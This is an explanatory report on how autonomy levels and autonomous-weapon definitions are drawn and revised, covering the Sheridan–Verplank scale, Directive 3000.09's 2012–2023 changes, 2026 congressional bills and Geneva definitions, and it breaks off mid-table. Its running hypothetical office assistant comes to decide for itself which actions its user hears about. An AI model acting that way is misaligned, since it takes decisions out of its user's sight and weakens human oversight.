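# How Autonomy Levels Are Redefined as Systems Become More Capable

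## What is a level of autonomy, and what does it mean to redefine one?

A level of autonomy is a category that describes how much of a task a machine does, and which decisions it makes, without a person. Armed forces sort weapons into such categories, and carmakers sort driving systems. AI companies and researchers now sort AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The category can affect whether a rule applies, what a supplier has promised and who pays after an accident. People revise the categories as the machines improve, and a revision can change what people still decide even when it looks like a minor edit.

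Suppose an AI office assistant spends its first year asking its user before every action, such as sending an email, moving a meeting or paying an invoice. Its maker then updates it to ask only before "important" actions. The maker can still describe it as an assistant that acts with the user's approval, and the description is not exactly false. But the assistant now takes most actions without the user seeing them, and something has to determine which actions are important. If the assistant makes that judgment, it is also deciding when to involve the user, which is not on anyone's list of its tasks.

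### Automation, autonomy and the loop

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation agency's design standard for human factors, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a person used to carry out, as a dishwasher does. Autonomy usually adds some choice about what to do. Frizell et al. (2024), writing on human factors, use the word only for processes that make decisions and adapt to changing surroundings without help. They judge how free a process is from human control by how long it runs alone and how wide its scope is.

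Engineers do not always strictly distinguish autonomy from automation. The Defense Science Board, a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, counts any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. Its *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) traces the engineering use of "autonomy" to the spinning-ball governor that regulated steam engines.

Another set of terms describes the person's role in the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if each action needs their approval, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop if they neither approve actions nor watch them. The office assistant's user began in the loop for everything. After the update, the user is in the loop only for important actions, and is out of the loop for the rest unless the assistant shows a running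 log and a stop button.

Psychologists who study automation also use "out of the loop" to describe a person's state of attention. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), a critique of the levels that US regulators use for cars, describes how drivers whose only job is to monitor lose track of the situation after long quiet stretches. They are then out of the loop in this sense, even though their formal role puts them in it.

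### Ten levels, then four scores

The best-known scale comes from underwater engineering. It appears in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot of the time could do one-off jobs on the seabed alone, so engineers had to decide how to divide the work between an operator and a computer. In one laboratory system of the period, an operator could teach an arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, run the routine with one button, and take back control by pulling on the stick. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels, each a different division of work between operator and computer, paraphrased here.

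| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, until the person has worked out the whole job and hands it over for execution |
| 2 | Helps by setting out the options |
| 3 | Sets out options and suggests one, which the person may ignore |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it early enough for the person to stop it |
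| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether the person should hear about it |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether the person should hear about it |

Up to level 5, a person is in the loop. At level 6 the person is on the loop, and from level 7 the person learns of the action afterwards, if at all. The office assistant started at level 5. After the update, it stays at level 5 for important actions but operates at level 7 or 8 for the others. Its judgement of which actions are important belongs at level 9 or 10, where the computer decides what reaches the person.

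The scale's wording changed over time. By 2000, the top level of the version in circulation described a computer that decides everything and ignores the human, which is much starker than the 1978 text.

That version appears in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper also made a larger change by replacing the single level for a whole system with a separate score, from low to high, for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. This was meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far, since, in the paper's words, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

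The surveillance drone in the table below shows what is lost by using a single number. The machine's share of the drone's work is based on the Defense Science Board's account of unmanned aircraft. The ambulance dispatch system and all the scores are made up.

| Function | Surveillance drone | Score | Ambulance dispatch software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Points its sensors and keeps them on a target | 8 | Staff take the calls and type in the details | 3 |
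| Analysing it | Turns raw sensor data into target tracks | 7 | Staff judge the urgency, with prompts | 3 |
| Deciding | The crew choose what to follow | 1 | The software picks the ambulance | 9 |
| Acting | Flies itself between waypoints | 7 | The software sends the order | 8 |
| Average | | 5.75 | | 5.75 |

Both systems average 5.75, but they could hardly differ more on the third row. The average doesn't show this difference, which would matter to anyone who worries about machines making choices.

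Even four scores describe a system only at one moment. If the drone loses its radio link, it may turn round and fly home on its own, and for those minutes its score for deciding is no longer 1. The Defense Science Board made the same point about missions in general. The split between person and computer changes between take-off and landing, and it differs among functions running at the same time, so a system can be at several levels at once.

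### Capability, permission and use

The word "autonomy" also covers both what a machine can do and what people let it do. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) calls these self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Plainer names are capability, which is what a system can do without human help, and permission, which is what its operator, its maker or the law allows it to do without asking. The paper's example is NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more alone than they ever did. A mistake would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers on Earth micromanaged them. People can also give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, which the paper calls over-trust.

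A third term, exercised autonomy, is what a system in use actually does without a person deciding, and it can differ from the other two. An airliner's collision-avoidance system only tells the pilots to climb or descend, which puts it low on the ten-level scale. But procedures require the pilots to obey unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so the computer makes the choice and the pilots carry it out. In other cases, operators overrule a highly automated system so often that its nominal level means little. The Defense Science Board noted with admiration that troops often used unmanned systems in ways that the official requirements didn't cover and the engineers hadn't foreseen.

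The office assistant can rank differently on capability, permission and exercised autonomy. Suppose it can handle all of the accounts department's correspondence and payments, so its capability is high. Its settings let it pay invoices up to $500 without asking, which is a moderate level of permission. Its exercised autonomy is low with an accountant who distrusts it and uses it only to draft letters, but higher with a colleague who has the same software and settings and leaves it running overnight.

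People who work with levels disagree about what a level describes. Canellas and Haga read the driving levels as a description of what the automation can do, and they point out that under the industry standard that defines them, the levels are "assigned, rather than measured", based on what the manufacturer intends. According to the summary by Kaber (2019) in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Neelam Naikar, a specialist in the analysis of work, took levels to describe who actually does what, rather than who could do it.

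Autonomy levels can be defined by what a system is capable of, what it is permitted to do, or how people use it, and the choice matters because the technology keeps improving. If levels measure capability, better software alone can move a system to a higher level, even if nobody changes its instructions. If they measure permission, the system's level changes only when somebody changes a setting or a rule. If they measure use, the level can change because users have become more trusting or busier.

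### How a category changes

"Redefining" a level can mean at least five different things. The office assistant supplies an example of each.

- The threshold moves: "ask before any payment" becomes "ask before payments above $500".
- The criterion changes: the maker used to call the assistant "supervised" if a user approved its actions, and now does so if a user could have stopped them.
- The scope narrows: the approval rule covered all outgoing messages and now covers only those that leave the company.
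- The name changes: "autonomous mode" becomes "assisted mode" on the same software with the same settings.
- The words stay while practice moves: the manual still promises that a person approves every action, but the person now approves them fifty at a time.

A reader can find the first four changes by comparing two versions of a document. The fifth leaves no trace in the text, so finding it takes logs, interviews or direct observation of users. The changes do not always give the machine more freedom. A maker can lower a threshold after an accident, and a new name may be more accurate than the old one. In driving automation, a revision of the industry standard replaced the term "system capability" with "operational design domain", but both terms refer to essentially the same thing, the conditions in which a system can operate.

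The update to the assistant's settings appears to move a threshold from all actions to important ones. It also makes the fifth kind of change easier, because "important" has no fixed meaning. Next year the assistant might treat a $5,000 invoice as routine without anyone changing the wording of the settings.

### The case for dropping levels

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had seen the armed services, and even groups within one service, spend time and money reconciling competing definitions. They had also turned Sheridan's scale into development roadmaps, treating each level as a harder milestone than the last. The task force thought this was a misreading, because Sheridan's levels describe how an operator and a machine are interacting at a given moment in a mission, which makes them poor targets for a procurement programme.

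The task force's main complaint was that roadmaps of this kind focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its crew work together. Designers add functions, the functions fail in conditions nobody planned for, and the services then hire people to fill the gaps. Under the task force's proposed replacement, designers would specify whose work the automation supports, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, in which phase of the mission, and what the design gives up in exchange, such as resilience to surprises for peak performance in good conditions. The report illustrates that last trade with drone operations designed around 20 orbits, where demand grew to 85 orbits flown round the clock. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single unmanned combat air patrol.

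In fairness, the task force was asked to find ways for the Pentagon to use autonomy more aggressively. It objected to levels partly because they reinforce commanders' fears of machines beyond control, when in its view people supervise every such system to some degree. The task force was advising people who design and buy equipment. Its replacement framework was not meant to include a category to which a treaty or statute could attach a duty, and it contains none.

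Bradshaw and colleagues took up the Board's advice a year later and added reasons of their own, two of which bear on any attempt to write rules. First, levels cannot always be ranked. A machine that can do little by itself but operates with little outside control is low in one respect and high in the other, so it has no clear place on a single scale. Second, levels depend on the setting. A thermostat is about as autonomous as a machine can be at heating a living room, but it would be useless outdoors in Antarctica. Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that automating a function usually creates new work for people, such as supervising the machine and coordinating with it, rather than simply removing that function from their workload.

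Practitioners have reached similar conclusions from experience. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) cites a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had begun with strict, explicit levels for cockpit automation. The airlines learned that pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer in whatever combination suits the moment, and that these combinations do not form a scale from low to high. They rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker went through two well-known versions of the levels and asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody did.

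### What the defenders say

Jamieson and Skraaning wrote in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* built around an article by the engineer David Kaber. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber acknowledged standing criticisms of levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for outcomes. Kaber also accepted that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results, but defended levels on practical grounds, calling them "handy" and arguing that designers should not throw them away before someone offers a replacement. Kaber proposed adding more detail by describing each level's likely effects on the operator's performance, workload and awareness of the situation.

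Jamieson and Skraaning, who run simulator studies of nuclear plants and other complex processes, doubted that more detail would help. The best evidence for levels was a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments. Only four of them used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, and calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and routine performance in each. The correlation was 1 in one study, −0.816 in another and 0 in the other three. Five studies are little evidence for any conclusion, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may predict performance well enough in simple work. For complex work, though, a designer who used the levels to forecast how operators would cope would have done no better than chance.

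Other contributors wanted to repair the idea. Wickens (2017), who developed the four-function model with two co-authors, argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others would meet part of Kaber's concern about its usefulness in design. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, keeps levels in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* but treats the level as only one of several design choices. Designers set it separately for each function, and it can change during a task.

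Sheridan's own contribution did little to defend the levels. According to Canellas and Haga, Sheridan wrote that they were never a prescription for designing automation, and gave the driving levels as a key example of a scale that does not suit its context. Sheridan also doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines. EE World Online quotes Sheridan's view that design would remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

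By 2019 Kaber had limited the original levels to the concept stage, where a design team lists the feasible ways of splitting the work between people and machines and makes a first guess at the consequences. Designers then use other methods for detailed design and testing, and once the system is in operation, they should correct the early predictions with data on how people actually use it. In a summary of the special issue, Kaber also reports that Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous systems, considers levels useful in design only for classifying systems.

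Saying that levels of autonomy only classify systems dismisses them as a design tool, but classifying systems is most of a regulator's job. The experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed measured performance, workload and awareness, which are the right measures for a design tool. They did not test whether two inspectors looking at the same system would put it in the same class, as a legal category requires.

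## How has the United States defined autonomous weapons since 2012?

In November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board advised it to drop levels of autonomy, the Department of Defense adopted Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which sorts weapons by how autonomous they are. A weapon's category affects whether it needs approval from senior officials. The department amended the directive in 2017 and rewrote it in 2023, and the White House ordered another review in 2026. The definition of an autonomous weapon has barely changed since 2012, but the rules around it have changed more, including those on which weapons can skip approval.

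### The three categories

The 2012 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further input from a human operator. Some autonomous weapons are "human-supervised" ("operator-supervised" since 2023). These still choose and attack targets by themselves, but an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, which puts a person on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

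Semi-autonomous weapons may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer themselves to the target. A person only has to decide which targets to attack. The category also covers "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch. The Pentagon relies on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker detects only the selected targets when it switches on.

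Under the two main definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it can select targets, and semi-autonomous if its makers and users intend it to attack only targets a person has selected. Because the first definition depends on capability and the second on intent, a drone fits both if its software could choose targets but the army intends to use it only against targets a soldier has chosen.

### Which weapons need senior review

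The directive does not cover cyber systems, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines or unexploded ordnance. It also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, points out that this leaves out the CIA, which has long used armed drones, as well as police and border agencies. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters at a 2023 briefing covered by the trade outlet Breaking Defense that the directive does not cover laboratory research or field experiments either.

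Within the directive's scope, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use. In 2012 these were the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to check the design, the testing and the legal review. The 2012 text exempted three kinds of weapon from this process:

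- semi-autonomous weapons;
- human-supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that the weapons do not select humans as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as electronic jamming.

The deputy secretary of defense could also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

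It is unclear whether any weapon has ever gone through the review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to do so. Either no programme had met the conditions or the Pentagon had granted waivers. Reviews may have been unnecessary because the most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still experimental in early 2023. But when campaigners asked about past reviews in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons, so outsiders can't tell how the Pentagon applies its own categories in difficult cases.

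### What changed in 2017 and 2023

The original directive would expire in November 2022 unless the Pentagon reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years of its publication. In May 2017 the Department of Defense published a version with what it called administrative changes to titles and references. This version kept the definitions but dropped the expiry clause. Removing the clause had little effect, because a general Pentagon rule still required officials to update or cancel every directive within ten years.

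That rule led to the January 2023 rewrite. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews. The table compares the passages most relevant to what a weapon may do without a person.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Acts "without further intervention by a human operator" | Acts "without further intervention by an operator", whom the glossary defines as a person |
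| Target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
| Specific target group | No definition | A "discrete group of potential targets", but not a general class or type |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other operational limits |
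| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select new targets | No equivalent clause |
| Requests for a waiver | From the three reviewing officials, and never for the legal review | From any one of four officials, with no exception for the legal review |

Several of these edits matter less than they seem to. The 2012 glossary already defined the operator as a person, and a separate paragraph of the 2023 text still requires legal reviews, although the waiver clause no longer mentions them. The change from "determination" to "identification" seems more significant. A determination is a decision, whereas the directive lets semi-autonomous weapons identify possible targets. The words "for engagement" still distinguish deciding which targets to engage from identifying possible ones, but less clearly than before.

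The exemptions changed more. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2012 exemption for defensive weapons effectively required people to be near the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 exemption covers networked defences with no one on site. It also covers supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, even if the attack is not especially fast or large. The Navy therefore no longer needs senior approval to put a supervised system such as Aegis, its air and missile defence system, on an uncrewed vessel, as it would have under the 2012 text.

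Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a lot depends on the word "defending." In his example, the Army could, without senior review, give an autonomous cannon to a robot dog that carries supplies. If the robot wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight as long as it aimed at equipment and not at people, even though enemy tanks usually have people inside.

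Scharre doesn't comment on the removal of the clause about lost communications, the only 2012 rule on what a semi-autonomous weapon must be designed not to do. The definition still limits such a weapon to targets a person has selected, but it does so by describing the weapon's intended use. Designers no longer have a specific duty to ensure that a drone won't select its own target when it is out of radio contact.

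Other edits tightened the rules. A weapon with any mode meant to work autonomously no longer qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption from review. Patriot and Aegis both have such modes, although their defensive use may still be exempt on other grounds. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, environment or target set require new approval. Programme staff must also document why they think a weapon is exempt. According to Scharre, the old acquisition process had no step that required anyone to ask whether a weapon was exempt.

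### How officials and critics read the rewrite

Horowitz called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed their timing to the ten-year deadline. In *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks instead emphasized "dramatic advances in technology" and presented the update as a way to lead on safety as well as on new systems. Horowitz's description fits the core definitions but fits the exemptions less well, since some weapons that would have needed three approvals in 2012 needed none in 2023.

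Human Rights Watch also thought the rewrite had changed little, and considered this its main failing. The directive still banned no weapons, as Horowitz confirmed, and the Pentagon could still waive the review in cases of urgent need. At a briefing, the organisation raised several objections with a Pentagon official, including one about the definition of "unintended engagement", which the directive aims to minimise. The 2012 version defined this as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators had not meant to target, and the 2023 version changed the quoted words to "against". Human Rights Watch feared that the new wording left out indirect harm to civilians, but the official replied that the change was meant to broaden the term. The fear seems overstated, because both versions explicitly include unacceptable collateral damage.

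Its objection to the removal of the word "control" is stronger. The 2012 text repeatedly required designers to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system", and only some of those passages specified loss to unauthorised parties. The 2023 text refers only to interference by unauthorised parties. The official explained that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment", and that removing it was cleaner. But operators can lose control of a weapon without outside interference, and the directive no longer names that danger separately. It now falls under failures in general, which officials should reduce to "acceptable levels" under the 2023 glossary.

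### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

All the versions require that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but none defines "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. The phrase has been central to the American position in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where many other governments prefer "meaningful human control".

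There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. When many missiles are approaching a ship, the crew have no time to approve each shot, so they use their judgment to decide whether to switch on the automatic mode and against what kind of threat. An attack on a building may allow hours for checking. Requiring human approval of every shot would disable the ship's defences, but a rule loose enough for the ship would allow far too little care over the building. People can also exercise judgment earlier, when they choose the weapon, area and time limit, so a definition based only on the moment of firing would leave out much of the human judgment involved.

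Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not make clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who determines it. The second point is partly answered. For weapons that go through senior review, the reviewing officials must verify that the design allows appropriate judgment. For exempt weapons, the task falls mostly to the armed service developing the weapon, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Even if the appropriate level depends on context, the Pentagon could keep the standard flexible and still set minimum conditions, such as what an operator must know about a target before approving an attack, or how long a supervisor must have to stop one. Without any minimum, it is hard to see how an inspector could find a weapon in breach. Even with one, researchers would need to test whether supervisors use the time they have.

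### The scattered tanks

The 2012 directive let semi-autonomous weapons attack "specific target groups" but did not explain the term. The 2023 definition gives examples: a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A model of tank or aircraft does not qualify. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new text, because it determines how much a weapon can do before it counts as autonomous.

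Just Security describes a case that the definition does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks.

Suppose an operator sends a swarm of drones to attack a group of ten tanks. While the tanks stay together, the swarm is semi-autonomous because the operator chose a discrete group, though the drones may decide the order and timing of their attacks. The swarm remains semi-autonomous if the tanks scatter but a reconnaissance aircraft keeps each one in view and passes its position to the drones, because they are still following the ten tanks the operator chose.

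If the aircraft loses track of the tanks, however, the drones have only a type of vehicle and a search area to go on. They can't distinguish the original ten tanks from an eleventh of the same model that has driven in from elsewhere. In effect, their instruction has become "attack tanks of this model in this area", and the directive explicitly excludes a model of tank from its definition of a group. Restricting the search area limits the damage, but the targets are still specified only by type. On the most natural reading, the swarm stops being semi-autonomous when it begins to select on its own which tanks to treat as members of the formation, which happens before any drone attacks.

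A Pentagon lawyer could argue against this, since an operator did select the group, the definition has no time limit, and the directive accepts some uncertainty about what a homing missile will find. The comparison with missiles is good when the seeker switches on close to the target and little else is likely to be in view, but much weaker for a swarm that searches several square kilometres after the enemy has moved.

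The directive also says that a weapon must stop or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If the commander meant to hit only the formation in the reconnaissance picture, the drones should get operator input before searching, or break off if jamming has cut their radio link. But if the commander's orders already allowed a search, this rule does not require the drones to stop, and the clause on lost communications, which was a second safeguard, has been deleted.

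The Pentagon also classifies weapons before development and again before fielding, but the swarm in this example changes category in flight. Combatant commanders must get specific approval before using an exempt weapon outside its exemption. Investigators would need a record of how each drone picked its tank to check whether commanders had complied.

### Weapons held below their capability

Some weapons count as semi-autonomous mainly because of how armed forces choose to use them. Just Security's main example is the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American defence company Anduril. Anduril's Lattice software lets them recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, which matches the Pentagon's operator-supervised category. But according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator must make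 the final decision to attack or abort. That puts a person in the loop and makes the Altius, as used, a semi-autonomous weapon.

AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then dives into its target. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. The Switchblade would have remained semi-autonomous even if operators had used all its capabilities, because a person selected the target. The Altius, by contrast, would change category if its operators stopped making the final decision.

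Such a change might need only a new procedure or software setting. It is unclear how the 2023 directive applies to a weapon that could be changed in this way but whose users don't plan to do so. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes those with modes in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", and an unused ability is not obviously an intended mode. The flow chart also includes the question of whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" semi-autonomously. A programme office can truthfully answer yes about a drone that could start choosing its own targets the next day. The drone would need a senior review once the Pentagon formally changed its intended use, but a unit under pressure might start using it autonomously before then.

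Outsiders have already struggled to determine whether a foreign weapon acted autonomously. The Turkish company STM states that a human operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's strike missions. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya's civil war described how the drone may have been used against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, which STM disputes.

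### The dispute with Anthropic and the 2026 review

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, fell out over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, among other matters. Directive 3000.09 has no category called "fully autonomous", so it is unclear whether a ban in those words would cover a weapon that selects targets while an operator watches, which the directive counts as autonomous. The ban would probably not cover a model that suggests targets for a person to approve, because the directive allows that in semi-autonomous weapons. If the model is part of a planning system rather than a weapon, the directive may not apply. Just Security raises this problem about what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would work alongside human staff.

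In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the government to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains". It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. As of early December, the 2023 text was still the latest publicly known version, though the Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it.

### Congress tries to define human judgment

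In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote rules on autonomous weapons into its version of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lists what a weapon must provide to satisfy it. Operators must receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon must record its target selection data and logic. The bill would also put the existing review process into law, create a repository for failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. At the same time, it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

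The committee took substantial parts of this from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) requires supervision, a way to stop the weapon and manual control only "when appropriate given system design". This is close to circular, since a designer who leaves out the stop mechanism can argue that stopping the weapon was not appropriate to the design. The requirement to keep records of targeting and operators' actions has no such qualification, although the whole list applies only as far as practicable. Investigators could use those records to find out what the scattered-tank swarm did.

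Kelly's bill would also change which weapons need review. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision" before the Pentagon could field it. The requirement depends on what the weapon can do, so a programme office could not avoid it by saying that it intended to use the weapon semi-autonomously. The committee's bill also relies on the testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

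The committee sent the defence bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports. The House version orders updates to autonomous weapons policy. The last action BillTrack50 (2026) lists for the Senate bill is the 23 July withdrawal of a motion to begin considering it. Senators can still renew the motion or move the text into another bill, so it is unsettled whether the autonomy rules will become law.

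### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, which the Senate committee's bill would provide. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers instead if Congress does not act.

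The memo tasks the command with rapidly building and sustaining large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. Its commander would also share the duty under the 2023 directive to make sure nobody uses a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without approval.

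## What have governments agreed counts as an autonomous weapon?

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, and other governments have written their own definitions. On 4 September 2026, government experts meeting in Geneva adopted by consensus a description of lethal autonomous weapons, the nearest thing to an international definition. It covers weapons according to what they can do, and some weapons that armed forces have owned for decades appear to meet it. Britain and China had earlier used much narrower definitions, which no existing weapon met.

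### Definitions that no weapon met

Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems in a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. Such a system had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". A commander would tell it what to achieve, and it would choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. A machine that followed pre-set rules counted as "automated", even if people had little to do with its operation. No machine of the time understood a commander's intent, so Britain could say that it had no autonomous weapons and promise not to develop any, without giving up any existing weapons. The ministry repeated the definition in 2017, and a year later a House of Lords committee complained that it was out of step with those used by most other governments.

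It is also hard to see how anyone would inspect a weapon for understanding. A language model can now turn a general order into a plan, so whether a model directing a group of drones passes the British test might depend on how the inspector defines understanding.

China's 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks listed five features, all of which a weapon must have to count as a lethal autonomous weapon. It must carry a lethal payload, act without human intervention or control throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once it has started. It must also kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and learn from its surroundings and develop beyond what people expected.

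Few armed forces would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that attacked anything in its path. The laws of war also prohibit indiscriminate weapons, so the fourth feature limits the category to weapons that are already illegal. That spring, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under China's own definition, the ban would not have required it to give up anything.

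### The Red Cross definition and the Harpy

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined autonomous weapons for a 2014 meeting of experts as those that can "independently select and attack targets". It called the tasks involved, such as acquiring and tracking a target, the weapon's "critical functions". A 2018 briefing by UNA-UK, the British branch of the United Nations Association, quotes a fuller version of the definition, in which selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it.

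The ICRC's definition sets no minimum level of intelligence, so a simple machine can qualify. It depends only on how a weapon finds and attacks targets. A crude drone that picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if an operator steers it, while a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not one if a pilot decides what it attacks.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the late 1980s, shows how much these definitions differ. Its crew programme it with a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for, then launch it. It circles the area, and if it detects a matching signal, it dives at the radar and explodes without anyone approving the attack.

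| Definition | Does the Harpy meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2011 | No | It matches signals against a list and has no grasp of what its commander wants |
| China, 2018 | No | It attacks only radars and does not learn, so it lacks at least two of the five features |
| ICRC | Yes | It searches for, selects and attacks a target without a person's intervention |

China bought Harpys in the 1990s, so its armed forces already owned them when China's diplomats proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that excluded them. The ICRC would have called the Harpy autonomous.

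The ICRC's definition is also the easiest to test. An inspector could switch on a suitable radar in the search area and see whether the drone dives without anyone ordering it to. But the definition is too broad for governments' purposes if they want to exclude the automatic modes of missile defences, which many navies rely on. A government that expects a new category to bring restrictions has good reason to keep such weapons out of it.

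### How the Geneva text changed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, which began meeting in 2017. According to a United Nations (2025) meeting report, the group's 2023 mandate was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate left open whether that instrument would be a binding treaty. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over the next three years and revised a draft as the talks went on.

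International lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the adopted definition, paragraph 25 of the group's final report, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Sari's earlier paper, *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), gives the chair's mid-2026 wording. The table compares both wordings with the December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

| Part of the definition | December 2025 draft | Mid-2026 draft | Adopted 4 September 2026 |
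|---|---|---|---|
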